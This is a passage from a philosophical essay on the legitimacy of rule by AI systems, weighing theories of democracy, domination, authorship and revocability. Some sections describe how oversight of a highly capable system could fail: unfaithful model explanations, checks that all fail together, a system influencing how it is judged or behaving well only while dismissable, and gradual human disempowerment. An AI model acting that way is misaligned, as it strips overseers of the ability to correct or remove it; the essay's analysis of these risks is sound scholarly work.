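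Mikhail Volkov replies in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public, and that algorithms do not seem to be subject to those duties in the way human rulers are. For example, an official who refuses to explain your tax bill may be hiding a bribe and in any case owes you an honest answer, but a program that can't explain the bill has not broken a promise or treated you with contempt. Volkov concludes that critics of rule by algorithm need a different argument.

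This is a useful correction to Danaher, but it helps the case for AI rule less than it might seem to, because human officials would still collect the taxes. If they owe you a reason for taking your money, they still owe it when a machine has set the amount, and they can't give it if nobody understands the machine. Volkov's reply would be stronger in a state with no human officials.

### What citizens would need to know

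Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, places the duty to explain on whoever governs, whether or not they use a computer. He argues that power over others must serve good ends, stay within proper limits and be held by the right people. In a democracy, those are the people the public has authorised, so the public must be able to find out whether they are using their power properly. Lazar thinks they owe explanations mainly to the whole community, not just to a person whose benefits they cut.

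Lazar compares authorisation to consent. If you agree to something without knowing what it is, your agreement may not count, and the same seems true when a public authorises power that someone will use in secret. He also imagines a town that appoints 100 litter wardens at random and keeps no record of their names. When one of them tells you to pick up some rubbish, you can't tell whether they have any authority, and Lazar thinks they therefore have none.

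The wardens show that people must be able to check who holds an office, but not that they must understand how the office-holder thinks. Citizens could know which law gave the ministry's system its power without being able to follow any of its calculations. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Lazar asks for more than that and would require governments to show that a system's training data are suitable evidence and that the system makes the right decisions for the right reasons.

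That last requirement is hard to meet, because the reasons a language model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Zeynep Pamuk argues that governments should spend less effort explaining the algorithm and more justifying the decision to use it. Pamuk criticises two popular kinds of explanation. One is to tell people what they would have to change to get a different result. A foreign student might learn that she would have kept her US visa if she had left certain phrases out of her social media posts. This shows her how to avoid trouble but not whether the policy is fair, and it gives the government influence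 over what she writes. The other is to publish technical details, which gives most of the power to the few experts who can interpret them.

Pamuk would instead require officials to defend the whole system in public. They would have to state its aims, which mistakes they chose to tolerate, and which groups gain or lose. Her best example is the algorithm the British government used to assign A-level grades, which decide university places, when the pandemic prevented exams in 2020. Almost 40% of the grades were lower than students had expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Officials said they had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep results close to those of earlier years. People could then see which choice had caused the unfairness. They protested, the government withdrew the grades within days, and two senior officials left their posts.

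Pamuk argues that this algorithm would have passed Lazar's procedural tests, since the education secretary had authorised it, it followed rules, and it broke no discrimination law. Lazar could still object that it did not serve good ends. The case is also easy for Pamuk, as she partly acknowledges, because the algorithm used a fairly simple formula and no machine learning. But her proposal would suit the ministry's tax system well. Although few taxpayers could follow its calculations, most could understand and debate why the government had chosen a particular weight for inequality.

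Slater makes the strictest claim, that people cannot authorise a decision unless they are sufficiently informed about it. On this view, Landru's laws would need a public vote and reasons that at least some people could understand and explain to the rest. This seems right about authorising a particular decision. A patient can't properly consent to an operation without knowing its purpose and main risks. But people also authorise decision-makers. If you give your sister power of attorney, her choices can bind you even if you know nothing about them. You do need to know whether she is trustworthy and how to take the power back. A public could authorise an AI system in the same way, without becoming the author of its laws.

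### Whether ordinary legislation does any better

On 21 December 2020, leaders of the US Congress released a 5,593-page spending bill, and both chambers passed it before midnight. No legislator could have read it all. Professional drafters write most of the text of bills in Washington and London, and lobbyists write some of it. In 2019 USA Today and its partners reported that over eight years, state legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model texts, many written by industry groups, and that more than 2,100 of the bills had become law.

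If people must be informed about every provision they authorise, these laws fail as badly as Landru's would. Danaher accepts that citizens already defer to experts whose reasoning they can't follow, but calls this a compromise that people should escape if they can. A defender of existing legislatures could answer that nobody needs to read everything. Unions read the clauses on wages, hospitals read those on health, and each can warn the public. For example, the 2020 bill let companies deduct the full cost of business meals from restaurants, and voters who disliked this could find out which senators had voted for the bill.

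That answer depends on having enough time and enough readers, and AI could provide more of both. A legislator with a good model could learn in an hour what a 5,593-page bill would do to her district and which clauses came from a lobbyist. She might then have more authorship of the law than her predecessors had of theirs, even if another AI system had drafted it. But if the same system wrote the bill and explained it to her, she would probably never learn of its mistakes.

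## Which objections to rule by the wise apply to a machine

Many familiar objections to epistocracy are about placing some people above others, and they may not apply when the ruler isn't a person. A woman who fails Brennan's voter exam learns that officials consider her less fit to vote than her neighbour who passed, and she must obey laws he helps make. If an AI system makes the laws instead, neither of them votes. The system may know far more about taxes than either of them, but its power does not rank her below him.

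### Equality when nobody has a say

Niko Kolodny thinks democracy matters mainly because it protects people from social hierarchy. In a 2023 book he argues that everyone has a claim against being subordinate to others. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Pecking Order* (2024) describes this subordination as unequal power, authority or regard. Slavery and caste are the extreme cases. The state is also worrying because it is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people", and its power is vast and almost impossible to escape.

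*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) sets out Kolodny's solution, which is that everyone subject to officials' power should have as much opportunity as anyone else for informed and autonomous influence over how officials use it. If you then dislike a tax, you can't complain that you are beneath a particular person because they had more influence over it.

This requirement concerns how much say people have relative to one another and sets no minimum. If anyone has a say, everyone should have an equal say, but citizens under a machine that takes no instructions would be equal because none of them would have any influence. The machine could not be their superior either, just as a calculator is not the social superior of people who are worse at arithmetic. Kolodny (2025) holds in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* that only "natural individuals" can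 stand in relations of inferiority and superiority to each other.

People who are equally powerless over a machine's laws can still be unequal under them. The laws could leave workers at the mercy of their employers, or reserve the best jobs for one caste. Kolodny considers a society in which everyone is equally powerless to change its basic frameworks, and he thinks people still have a complaint if those frameworks give some of them more power or unmerited regard than others. The machine would therefore have to make laws that treat people as equals. A good enough machine would do that, perhaps more reliably than an electorate with a permanent majority.

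Kolodny requires little for votes to count as equal. On his test, two people's votes are equal if they have the same chance of deciding the result, assuming that every pattern of other votes is equally likely. He accepts that a country could pass this test even if a permanent minority lost every vote, or if politicians drew district boundaries to suit themselves. He also leaves open whether avoiding subordination requires equal influence at all. So his argument counts strongly against giving graduates extra votes but hardly at all against rule by a machine that nobody controls.

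*Democracy and Social Equality*, a critique of views like Kolodny's, would weaken the argument against rule by human experts as well. It contends that unequal political power is at most contingently connected to social inequality. Central bankers, for example, have a lot of power over people's mortgages, but few borrowers regard them as their betters. But it is harder to believe that a small group could hold all the powers of a legislature for generations without becoming a ruling class.

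### An umpire from outside

Viehoff's *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* also bases the authority of democracy on equality, but begins with friendship and marriage. Viehoff imagines a couple who want to lead a Christian life. One of them, a church deacon, knows much more about what such a life requires. They would come closer to their ideal if the deacon made the important decisions, but they would no longer be equals, so they have reason to decide together even if some decisions are worse. Viehoff thinks fellow citizens also have reason to relate as equals, and so should not let unequal power settle how they live together.

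He uses a tax code to show how this can create a duty to obey. Suppose the country has code C, and a slightly better code, C\*, would differ only by exempting you. If a tax inspector would ignore it, you could bring about C\* by not paying. If only results mattered, you should do it. But you would be settling a shared question through an advantage that most people lack. You owe the tax because C came from a procedure that gave nobody more say than anyone else, even if C was the wrong choice.

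Viehoff holds that this authority does not depend on citizens having any positive influence, and he accepts that even coin flips could have authority. Two people can remain equals if they let an impartial outsider settle their disputes, because the outsider is not part of their relationship. An AI system seems well suited to be that outsider. The couple could ask it how to lead a Christian life and get better answers than the deacon's, without putting either spouse in charge.

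This result is surprising because Viehoff also argues that experts lack authority over people who can't recognise them as experts. But an umpire's authority does not come from expertise, so citizens would not need to know that the machine was wise. They would only have to agree on which machine was the umpire, provided its laws were not too unjust.

Viehoff gives two other reasons for preferring democracy to coin flips. Democracy may decide better, but that is no objection to a machine that decides better still. Deliberating and voting may also be valuable in themselves as ways of exercising political agency. This does count against rule by a machine, but it concerns self-rule, which Viehoff distinguishes from equality. His appeal to equality leaves out the same objection to foreign rule. The subjects of a colonial governor who treated them all alike would be equal to one another, and their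 main complaint would be that they did not govern themselves.

### A master who is not a person

Pettit's objection is harder to avoid when the ruler is a machine, because it concerns being in anyone's power, whatever their rank. On his account, you are dominated in a choice if another agent, whether a person or a group, could interfere with it more or less at will, for example by removing an option, penalizing it or deceiving you about it.

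Lovett and Zuehl deny that the legislative algorithm is an agent, but Pettit defines agency more broadly. A system is an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. A team of lifeguards counts even if it follows a ready-made plan for each kind of emergency, and it would dominate swimmers if it had unlimited power to decide who could enter the water. The finance ministry's AI system would probably qualify as an agent if it revised tax rates as the economy changed. Pettit adds that a dominating agent must be aware of its power. A machine that took its own power into account when making plans might meet this condition, though he does not discuss the case.

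A state can dominate people by keeping them inside its borders, by treating similar people differently, or by choosing whatever laws it likes for everyone. A constitution could stop an AI ruler from doing the first two, provided that people could enforce it. Limiting the third requires popular control, in which citizens choose who governs and challenge decisions in the courts, in the media and on the streets. Pettit thinks this control is adequate if people who lose have good reason to attribute their loss to bad luck. Someone who learns that the state will build a prison behind her house should be able to think that the decision did not depend on ill will towards her.

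An AI ruler would fail this test even if it had no grudge against her, just as a kind master would who had no grudge against his slave. Pettit requires the bad luck to come from a system that citizens control together, and under full AI rule they control nothing.

Pettit's objection therefore applies to a machine without controllers, as long as the machine is an agent. It is less clear how much weight the objection deserves if the machine is flawless. Pettit holds that being in someone's power is bad however unlikely they are to use it, which is convincing about a slave's master. But if a flawless machine could not issue an unjust law, it would lack much of the power that makes a master frightening.

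### The people behind the machine

A company or government agency builds every real machine, chooses its training data, writes its goals and updates it, and whoever owns the computers can switch it off. Human beings do all of this, and most of them pay tax.

Small changes to the system can greatly benefit the people who make them. In the earlier example of three people, policy B, which is better for the poorest, scores higher when aversion to inequality (ε) is 0.40, but policy A scores higher at 0.35. An engineer who lowered ε from 0.40 to 0.35 would raise the richest person's income by a third and cut the poorest person's by more than half. Few citizens would notice a change of 0.05 in one number, and the system might offer a plausible economic reason for the new policy.

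The arguments from equality then apply again. Kolodny observes that people with more opportunity to influence the frameworks everyone lives under have more power over others. Viehoff's umpire is no longer impartial if a player can reprogram it. The taxpayer who could move the country from C to C\* gained only a personal exemption, whereas the system's owner could rewrite the code for everyone.

The owner might promise never to interfere. Pettit argues that on Kolodny's view such restraint could be enough to avoid subordinating anyone, because powerful people subordinate others only if they use or endorse their power, or if the others submit to it. Pettit's example is the marriage in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, where the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If Torvald regretted that power and never used it, Nora might no longer be subordinate, but Pettit thinks she would still be dominated.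 Citizens would be in the same position under a well-meaning AI company.

Pettit also distinguishes an agent who has power over you from one who might come to have it. A company that can update the ruling system dominates citizens now, even if it never updates it. A thief who might steal the company's passwords does not dominate anyone yet, though citizens have reason to worry about the theft if it is likely. Better security would make the theft less likely but would not reduce the company's power over citizens.

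Democracies also give some people special power, but Kolodny lists conditions that can keep officials from being everyone else's superiors. There must be impersonal reasons for their power, and they must use it only for those reasons, live under their own decisions and answer to citizens, who must have an equal opportunity to influence them. The people who control an AI system could meet the same conditions. An elected assembly could choose the system's goals, and a public agency could publish and test each update.

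But citizens would then be governing through the assembly, and the machine would hold only delegated power. Without the assembly, the machine avoids hierarchy only if nobody can change it. Its builders could arrange this by destroying every password when it began to rule, but then nobody could correct its mistakes. Once the builders had died, they could not be anyone's superiors on Kolodny's view, because he thinks people can be subordinate only to those they interact with.

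### Checks that fail together

An obvious solution is to have several public bodies watch the machine and its controllers. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* examines whether this could work for a system far more capable than any human institution. The imagined system has authority only in a limited field, such as checking that countries obey a treaty. Humans can override it and must periodically renew its mandate. They can also assume that it is at least trying to do its job.

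Even so, the arrangement fails four of the paper's six standards. Better institutions might fix two of these failures, the dependence on a single system and the tendency of that system's field to grow. Legislatures would hand over more tasks because the system did them better, it would take on others in emergencies, and some problems would cross the boundary of its field. According to the paper, the other two failures, of legitimacy and freedom from domination, require new political theory, because existing theories assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds.

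Its most original claim is that the checks on a vastly more capable system can all fail for the same reason. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its governor and refuse to reappoint him, so one check can work when another is weak. The checks on the more capable system all depend on whether humans can tell its good decisions from its bad ones. An explanation is no use if nobody can follow it, a hearing achieves little if the questioners can't judge the answers, and people who can't recognise failure won't know when to dismiss the system.

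Suppose a government has three checks, each of which catches 70% of abuses. If they fail independently, all three miss an abuse only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If all three rely on the same experts, who understand the system's decisions 70% of the time, they all miss an abuse 30% of the time, and a fourth check that relied on those experts would not help.

The paper supports this with examples from existing institutions but gives no measurements of how quickly oversight would fail. People can also recognise some failures, such as a famine, without understanding what caused them. The paper argues in response that a very capable system could influence the measures people use to judge it, and that people would struggle to work out what would have happened without it. This would be a serious obstacle to detecting that a tax system slows growth by half a percentage point a year, but a much smaller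 obstacle to detecting a famine. Several AI systems with different goals could also check one another, a possibility the paper mentions but does not analyse.

Citizens who can't evaluate a machine can't tell what its engineers have done to it either, so weaker oversight of the machine gives more power to the few people who understand it. If even the engineers stopped understanding it, they would lose some of that power, and the country would come closer to having a ruler without human controllers, but citizens would have no reason to believe that this ruler was flawless.

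### A people's moral achievements

Donahue concludes that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply when the ruler is an AI that decides better than any human. This is largely true in the ideal case, where no humans control the AI. Kolodny's and Viehoff's arguments then have little force, and the demographic objection does not apply because no privileged group rules. Pettit's objection still applies, however, and the others would apply again if humans controlled the AI.

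Donahue still rejects AI rule because he thinks no form of epistocracy gives a people, as opposed to individuals, adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement. He calls this the Collective Moral Achievement Objection.

For example, in May 2015 Irish voters approved same-sex marriage by 62% to 38%. If an AI ruler had issued the same law, couples would have gained the same right, but the Irish people would have had no part in granting it. A disapproving father could still have changed his mind and gone to his son's wedding, but some good things can't be done by individuals alone, because they require a country to change its laws.

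Spelled out, the reasoning seems to be this:

1. It is valuable for a people to have the opportunity to build a record of moral achievement.
2. A good law belongs on that record only if the people's own judgement and effort did much to bring it about.
3. Under AI rule, the machine's judgement does most of that work.
4. So AI rule denies a people something valuable, even if every law is just.

This objection differs from the argument about authorship, because people who vote for an unjust law are its authors but have not achieved anything moral. The objection also applies to a council of human experts, since the achievements would belong to the council. It is less convincing against Mill's plural voting, where everyone still takes part.

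People can also achieve political change without the vote. In 1792, when most Britons could not vote, about 390,000 people signed petitions against the British slave trade, and Parliament abolished the trade in 1807. Campaigners could petition an AI ruler too, but a ruler that was always right would have banned the trade before anyone signed, so the campaign would have had nothing to achieve.

Choosing a good AI ruler might itself be a moral achievement. It would be admirable for a prosperous majority to adopt a system knowing that it would raise their taxes to help the poor. But that would be a single decision, and people born a century later would merely inherit it. If citizens voted every five years on whether to keep the system, they could achieve more by renewing its mandate after it had done something right but unpopular, such as admitting refugees during a recession. They would achieve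 less if they renewed it only because it had made them rich. Under full AI rule they could not dismiss the system, so keeping it would not be their achievement. Donahue's objection is therefore much stronger against a permanent AI ruler than against one that citizens can remove. Its strength against a removable ruler depends on how much opportunity is "adequate".

When a people builds a record of achievement, it is often others who suffer in the meantime. Between the petitions of 1792 and the abolition of the slave trade in 1807, British ships carried hundreds of thousands of enslaved Africans across the Atlantic. A machine that ended the trade in 1792 would have deprived Britons of a moral achievement, but that would have been no reason at all to let the trade continue.

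The record can also be shameful. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it granted £20 million in compensation to slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. If a people deserves credit for its good laws, it must also deserve blame for its bad ones. Under an AI ruler, Britain would have had neither the achievement of abolition nor the disgrace of compensating only the slave owners.

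Donahue could reply that a people does not need atrocities to have something to achieve. It can decide how much to give to poorer countries, or whether to pay more tax now so that later generations inherit less debt. He thinks his objection should guide how governments use digital technology, however good machines become at finding the right answer. On questions like aid and debt, his objection would seem to favour an AI system that tells citizens what each choice would do for other people and leaves them to decide whether to make the sacrifice.

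## Correcting mistakes and taking power back

An instrumentalist, who cares only about results, may give Donahue's objection little weight, because better laws usually matter more than who gets the credit for them. But results include a ruler's worst mistakes as well as its average performance, and some mistakes are much harder to undo than others. An instrumentalist could therefore accept that an AI system decides better than voters and still refuse to give it power that voters can't take back.

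### Getting rid of bad rulers

In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1988) asks how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. Modern democracies make this possible by letting a majority dismiss the government. Popper thought that political theorists since Plato had wrongly concentrated on who should rule.

Popper does not claim that majorities are usually right. Even if voters were so ignorant that they might as well toss a coin at each election, a tyrannical government would have only a 3% chance of surviving five elections in a row. Coin-tossing voters would dismiss good governments just as often, so some knowledge helps. Popper thinks people who have lived under a government are at least somewhat qualified to judge it.

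The test depends on having an alternative. Popper opposed proportional representation partly because a leader who loses a majority can often stay in office by finding a small coalition partner. Similarly, if a country could replace its finance ministry's AI system only with the same developer's next model, voting to dismiss it would change little. Full AI rule fails the test no matter how good the system is, because nobody can lawfully remove it.

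### Keeping any group from taking over the state

The political theorist Samuel Bagg also defends democracy without relying on voters' wisdom. In *The Power of the Multitude*, he accepts much of the evidence that voters are ignorant and finds the mathematical arguments for the wisdom of crowds unconvincing. He values elections because they hinder what he calls state capture, in which a faction uses the state for its own ends at everyone else's expense.

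A government that might lose the next election has a reason to respect limits on its power, since its opponents could soon hold the same power. Rival parties can also organise against it. These restraints are weaker in the political meritocracy that the philosopher Daniel Bell proposes, partly on the model of China and Singapore, because its leaders would judge who has merit and could promote their allies. Brennan's voter exam has a similar weakness, because a party that rigged the exam once could easily win the next election and then rig it again.

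Voters don't need to understand policy for this to work. Many follow the leaders of groups they belong to, and politicians avoid some abuses because they might lose votes. Bagg's *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power* describes the vote as a reserve of power whose constant presence matters more than any particular use. According to the review *Avoiding Capture*, his 2024 book rejects the idea that democracy is collective self-rule and values democracy for the opportunities it gives people to challenge whoever holds power.

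An AI system's owners could benefit from defining good performance, much as Bell's officials could benefit from defining merit, even though the system itself might have no faction to favour and no wish to stay in power.

Bagg's case also depends on his judgement that rule by the able would bring few benefits to offset the danger. That is plausible for voter exams, but an AI system could make far better decisions than voters, so an instrumentalist has to compare the benefit with the risk.

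### What a permanent mistake would cost

Suppose a year under revocable rule, in which elected legislators can overrule or dismiss any AI system they use, is worth 100 points, and a year under an AI ruler that nobody can remove is worth 110. But each year this ruler has a probability p of starting to pursue a wrong goal, and from then on every year is worth nothing. Suppose also that the country has a 1% chance each year of ending for unrelated reasons, so it will last another 100 years on average.

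Every year under the AI ruler is then the same bet. With probability 1 − p the country gains 10 points. With probability p it loses 100 points a year for an expected 100 years, or 10,000 points. The two sides balance when:

10 × (1 − p) = 10,000 × p

This gives a p of about 0.1%, so revocable rule has the higher expected value if the yearly risk of disaster is above roughly 1 in 1,000. A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 adds up to a 9.5% chance of disaster over a century.

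| Change to the assumptions | Yearly risk at which the two are equal |
|---|---|
| No change | 1 in 1,001 |
| An ordinary year under the AI ruler is worth 200 | 1 in 101 |
| A year after the failure is worth 50 | 1 in 501 |
| The country can expect to last 1,000 years | 1 in 10,001 |
| An ordinary year under the AI ruler is worth 101 | 1 in 10,001 |
| People can undo the failure after five years | About 1 in 50 |

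The row where the AI ruler gains only one point may be the most realistic, because legislators under revocable rule can use the same system and follow its advice. Making its power permanent helps only when they would have wrongly overruled it. Someone who thinks legislators routinely ignore good advice, as Hanson does, will expect a larger gain.

The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same every year, that points add up, and that a country should maximise their expected total. It also leaves out the risk of permanent disaster under revocable rule, even though elected governments control nuclear weapons and some democracies have become dictatorships. If revocable rule had a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 of an equally permanent disaster, the break-even risk for the AI ruler would rise to about 1 in 480. An AI ruler that was both safer than elected governments and better in ordinary years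 would have the higher expected total.

Given the doubts about safety tests, nobody can now show that an AI ruler's yearly risk of failure is below 1 in 1,000, which is a reason to wait. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the AI ruler would never fail and a 10% chance that its yearly risk of failure is 1%. Handing over power today has an expected gain of about 447 points. If ten more years of revocable use would reveal which kind it is, waiting, then handing over power only if it is safe, raises the expected gain to about 814 points. Waiting would help less if a dangerous system behaved well while people could still dismiss it.

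### Whether people would lose the ability to decide

Revocable rule is safer only if people remain able to judge the system and replace it. Mill feared that a good despot would destroy this ability. He pointed out that such a despot would have to follow events in every district and attend to them all within a 24-hour day, which no king could do. An AI system could come much closer. Mill granted for the sake of argument that a despot could do all this, but asked what would become of "a mentally passive people" whose ruler did all their political thinking.

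He answered that hardly anyone bothers to think about a subject when their thoughts will have no effect, and that people with nothing to do for their country stop caring about it. He believed that the mild rule of Augustus left the Romans without the spirit to rebel against his cruel successor, Tiberius. In *On Liberty*, he argued similarly that if an efficient bureaucracy employed all the ablest people, the public outside it would lack the practical experience to criticise it or keep it in check.

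Mill's history is selective, and he relied on crude generalisations about "Oriental" peoples. South Korea and Taiwan became democracies in the late twentieth century after decades of authoritarian rule. But their governments had invested heavily in education, and Mill expected a real education to make people want control of their own affairs. Their citizens still staffed the ministries and ran the economy, which citizens under an AI ruler might not do.

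Some experimental evidence suggests that people do worse alone after relying on AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered reading comprehension questions. About half had an AI assistant, which the researchers later took away. On the last three questions, those who had lost the assistant skipped more questions and solved 76%, compared with 89% for those who had never had it. Earlier experiments with mathematics problems had similar results. These results only show what happens just after people lose help, and people might recover with practice.

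Evidence from skilled work is scarcer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors in Poland who examine the bowel for growths that can become cancerous. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI to help spot these growths, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the examinations they did without AI. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients could explain some or all of the drop.

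These results apply poorly to ordinary voters, who make political decisions only occasionally. Bagg notes that research on whether political participation improves people is discouraging. If voting teaches people little, they would lose little skill by giving it up, though they might still lose interest in politics.

The results are more worrying for legislators and officials, who, like the doctors, practise their skills daily. If nobody at the finance ministry had designed a tax schedule for thirty years, voters could dismiss the AI system and find that no one knew how to do its work. Officials could write practice schedules, but Mill would expect them to put little effort into work that changed nothing. The ministry might do better to let them set one real tax each year and accept a slightly worse result.

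### May a majority give up power for good?

Suppose 70% of voters approve a constitutional amendment that gives the AI system permanent power over taxes. Ellerman (2024), in *The Historical and Modern Arguments Against Contractual Slavery*, shows that many philosophers and lawyers would have seen nothing wrong with this. Roman jurists held that the people had transferred all their power to the emperor. Hugo Grotius argued in 1625 that since a person may lawfully become someone's slave, a people may hand itself over to a ruler. In the twentieth century, the libertarian Robert Nozick thought a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery. Ellerman concludes that consent is not enough for democracy, because people must also be able to take back the power they delegate.

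Mill thought the law was right to treat slavery contracts as void. He argued that the principle of freedom can't require someone to be "free not to be free", and that people's voluntary choices deserve respect partly because they are evidence of what is good for them. Someone who stays in a job they could leave probably gets something out of it, but we can't infer this about a slave, who can't leave. Similarly, if voters renew an AI system's mandate every five years, each vote is some evidence that it still serves them. If they transfer power permanently, they vote only once, before anyone has lived with the result.

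Philosophers disagree about what Mill's argument rests on. Sneddon reports that Gerald Dworkin took its main point to be preserving a person's liberty to make future choices, which would count against permanently transferring power even to an excellent ruler. Fuchs (2001) argues that Mill's view is consistently utilitarian. On that reading, a permanent transfer would be wrong only if it could be expected to make people worse off, so we would again have to weigh the risks.

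Many people find Mill's ban paternalistic, since adults make other irreversible choices, such as having children. This objection is much weaker in politics, because protecting people from other people's choices isn't paternalism. A person who sells himself gives up only his own freedom, but the 70% would also give up the power of the 30% who voted against them and of everyone not yet born.

Ordinary constitutions also bind people who never voted for them, but later generations can usually amend them. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy, and Popper thought that no majority, however large, should be entitled to abolish it. Such a ban permanently takes one decision away from the people to keep their other decisions open. An instrumentalist could support the ban as a precaution but allow that there might be exceptions, for instance if elected governments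 were very likely to cause a catastrophe that only an irremovable AI ruler could prevent.

Mill allowed a temporary dictatorship in an extreme emergency, if the dictator used it to remove obstacles to freedom. But a time limit does little good if the ruler controls the renewal. In March 1933, with police keeping Communist members away, the German parliament let Hitler's government make laws without it for four years. By 1937, when the law came up for renewal, every party except Hitler's was illegal.

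### How power could pass without a vote

A country might also lose control of AI systems without ever deciding to give it up. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police. Soldiers can also refuse an order to shoot protesters. If AI systems did most of this work and produced most of the taxable wealth, governments could ignore their citizens and still function. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to the public.

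This could happen without any AI system seeking power. Each ministry might adopt AI because it was cheaper, and each country because its rivals had. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant. Voters could still dismiss the government, so the country would formally pass Popper's test, but the next government would depend on the same systems. Strikes and protests would also lose much of their force once the state no longer needed the people taking part.

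Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out conflict. They describe trends that reinforce one another as if people would lose their power without organising to keep it. Borrowing an image from the historian Alex Roland, Jedlička argues that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

This is a fair criticism of any claim that disempowerment is inevitable. Most people in the surveys discussed earlier did not want AI to make the rules they live under, and some would surely fight an open attempt to give it that power. But the survey questions were about a clear transfer of power, and if the transfer were gradual, people might never face a single decision they could oppose. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies that profit from AI to use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Resistance would probably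 work best early, while governments still needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

A legislature could check whether it still had control by setting one year's taxes without the AI system. The tax schedule would probably be worse, but at the values assumed in the calculation, a whole year of worse government means a loss of 10 points, compared with an expected loss of 10,000 from a failure that nobody can reverse. If officials could not produce a workable schedule at all, the legislature would learn that it could no longer dismiss the system in practice, even though it had the legal power to do so. It could then start training people while the system was still working well.

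## How much worse democratic results may be before authorship gives way

A legislature that can still dismiss its AI system has to decide how much worse its own laws may be before it should stop writing them. Suppose it is good in itself for citizens to be joint authors of their laws, but an AI system would write better ones. Someone who cares only about results would let the system write them. Anyone else has to weigh authorship against results, and there are three main ways to do it. Authorship might always take priority, it might take priority until democratic results fall below some threshold, or people might trade the two off case by case.

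Unlike a threshold, a trade-off takes account of how much authorship is at stake. The two are easy to confuse because a value with a fixed weight also gives way at a fixed point. If we could score both values in points, and the threshold were an AI advantage of 50, authorship would give way at 50 however much of it was at stake.

| Law | AI's advantage | Value of authorship | Who decides, with a threshold | Who decides, with a trade-off |
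|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing quotas | 30 | 5 | Legislature | AI |
| Pensions | 30 | 40 | Legislature | Legislature |
| Conscription | 60 | 80 | AI | Legislature |

Most citizens have no intentions about fishing quotas that the law could express, so they lose little authorship if a machine sets the quotas. But many care a great deal about who decides whether the state may send them to war.

### Estlund on knowing better by enough

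In the conference draft *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund (2019) asks how strong the requirement of democracy is if rule by the wise would do far better. He compares such rule to paternalism, which overrides people's choices to prevent their mistakes. Adults usually have a right to make their own mistakes, even when someone else knows better. This right isn't based on wisdom, but competence still limits it, as it does for young children. Under what Estlund calls the competence gap proviso, interference can be justified when a person falls below some level of competence and someone else would avoid sufficiently serious errors. A competent adult does not lose the right just because a genius would choose better.

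Estlund then looks for a similar right in politics. In a democracy, everyone is subject to laws that other people voted for, but this subjection is symmetrical, because nobody has legal power over you that you lack over them. Perhaps people have a right against asymmetrical subjection, which epistocracy would infringe by giving some of them more votes. If competence limits the right to run your own life, it plausibly limits this right too. This right may even be the weaker of the two, because a vote is a share of power over other people, and you can claim much less freedom to ruin your neighbours' finances than your own.

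Minimum voting ages already set a standard of competence, so defenders of democracy must explain why that standard should be roughly where it is and not much higher. Estlund leaves them room to reply that the right against asymmetrical subjection might have fewer exceptions than the right against paternalism. When a democracy bans a dangerous drug for people's own good, the ban also binds the voters who supported it, so people can accept such laws without having to accept unequal votes.

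Estlund puts the same challenge to other defences of democracy, including his own. If some reasonable people would mistakenly reject rule by experts, why should everyone live under less just laws on their account? Defenders can answer that political equality matters more than the lost justice, or that democracy decides well enough for the loss to be small. Estlund doubts that the first answer is enough without some support from the second. He does not say how big a loss would justify epistocracy, and insists only that its opponents must answer the challenge.

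An AI ruler makes both answers harder to give. If nobody controlled it, its rule would not subject any citizen to another, and if it were accurate enough, the loss of justice under democracy would not be small. The case for democracy would then depend mostly on authorship.

### Letting authorship always win

Walzer (1981), in *Philosophy and Democracy*, imagines having two buttons on his desk, one to enact policy A and the other to enact policy B. He is convinced that A is right, but the people have chosen B. He thinks he should press B, because being right about A was a reason to argue for it in the assembly, not to impose it. The people have a claim to make the laws because they live under them, not because of what they know, so they have a right to act wrongly as well as stupidly.

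Walzer limits this right in three ways. The people must make general laws that do not single out individuals or groups. They can't give up their right to decide in future, or take it from some citizens. They can decide only about what is theirs, so they may redistribute their own income but not a neighbouring nation's. Within these limits, they may make whatever laws they choose, however bad the results are.

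The hardest case for this view is a law that respects all three limits and is a disaster for everyone. Suppose voters sincerely reject a vaccination programme during an epidemic, and 200,000 people from all parts of society die as a result. Estlund likens this problem to the "levelling down" objection to equality, that equality can require making some people worse off without making anyone better off. Walzer would tell the critics to persuade the voters, but the disease may spread before they can do so.

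Voters might also choose to end democracy, a case Estlund mentions at the start of his draft and then sets aside. Flanagan warns in *Elected Monarchs?* that theories which separate democracy sharply from justice may have to count an elected dictatorship as democratic. Walzer avoids this conclusion because he thinks the people can't give up their future right to decide, and he accepts that someone may have to enforce that limit against them.

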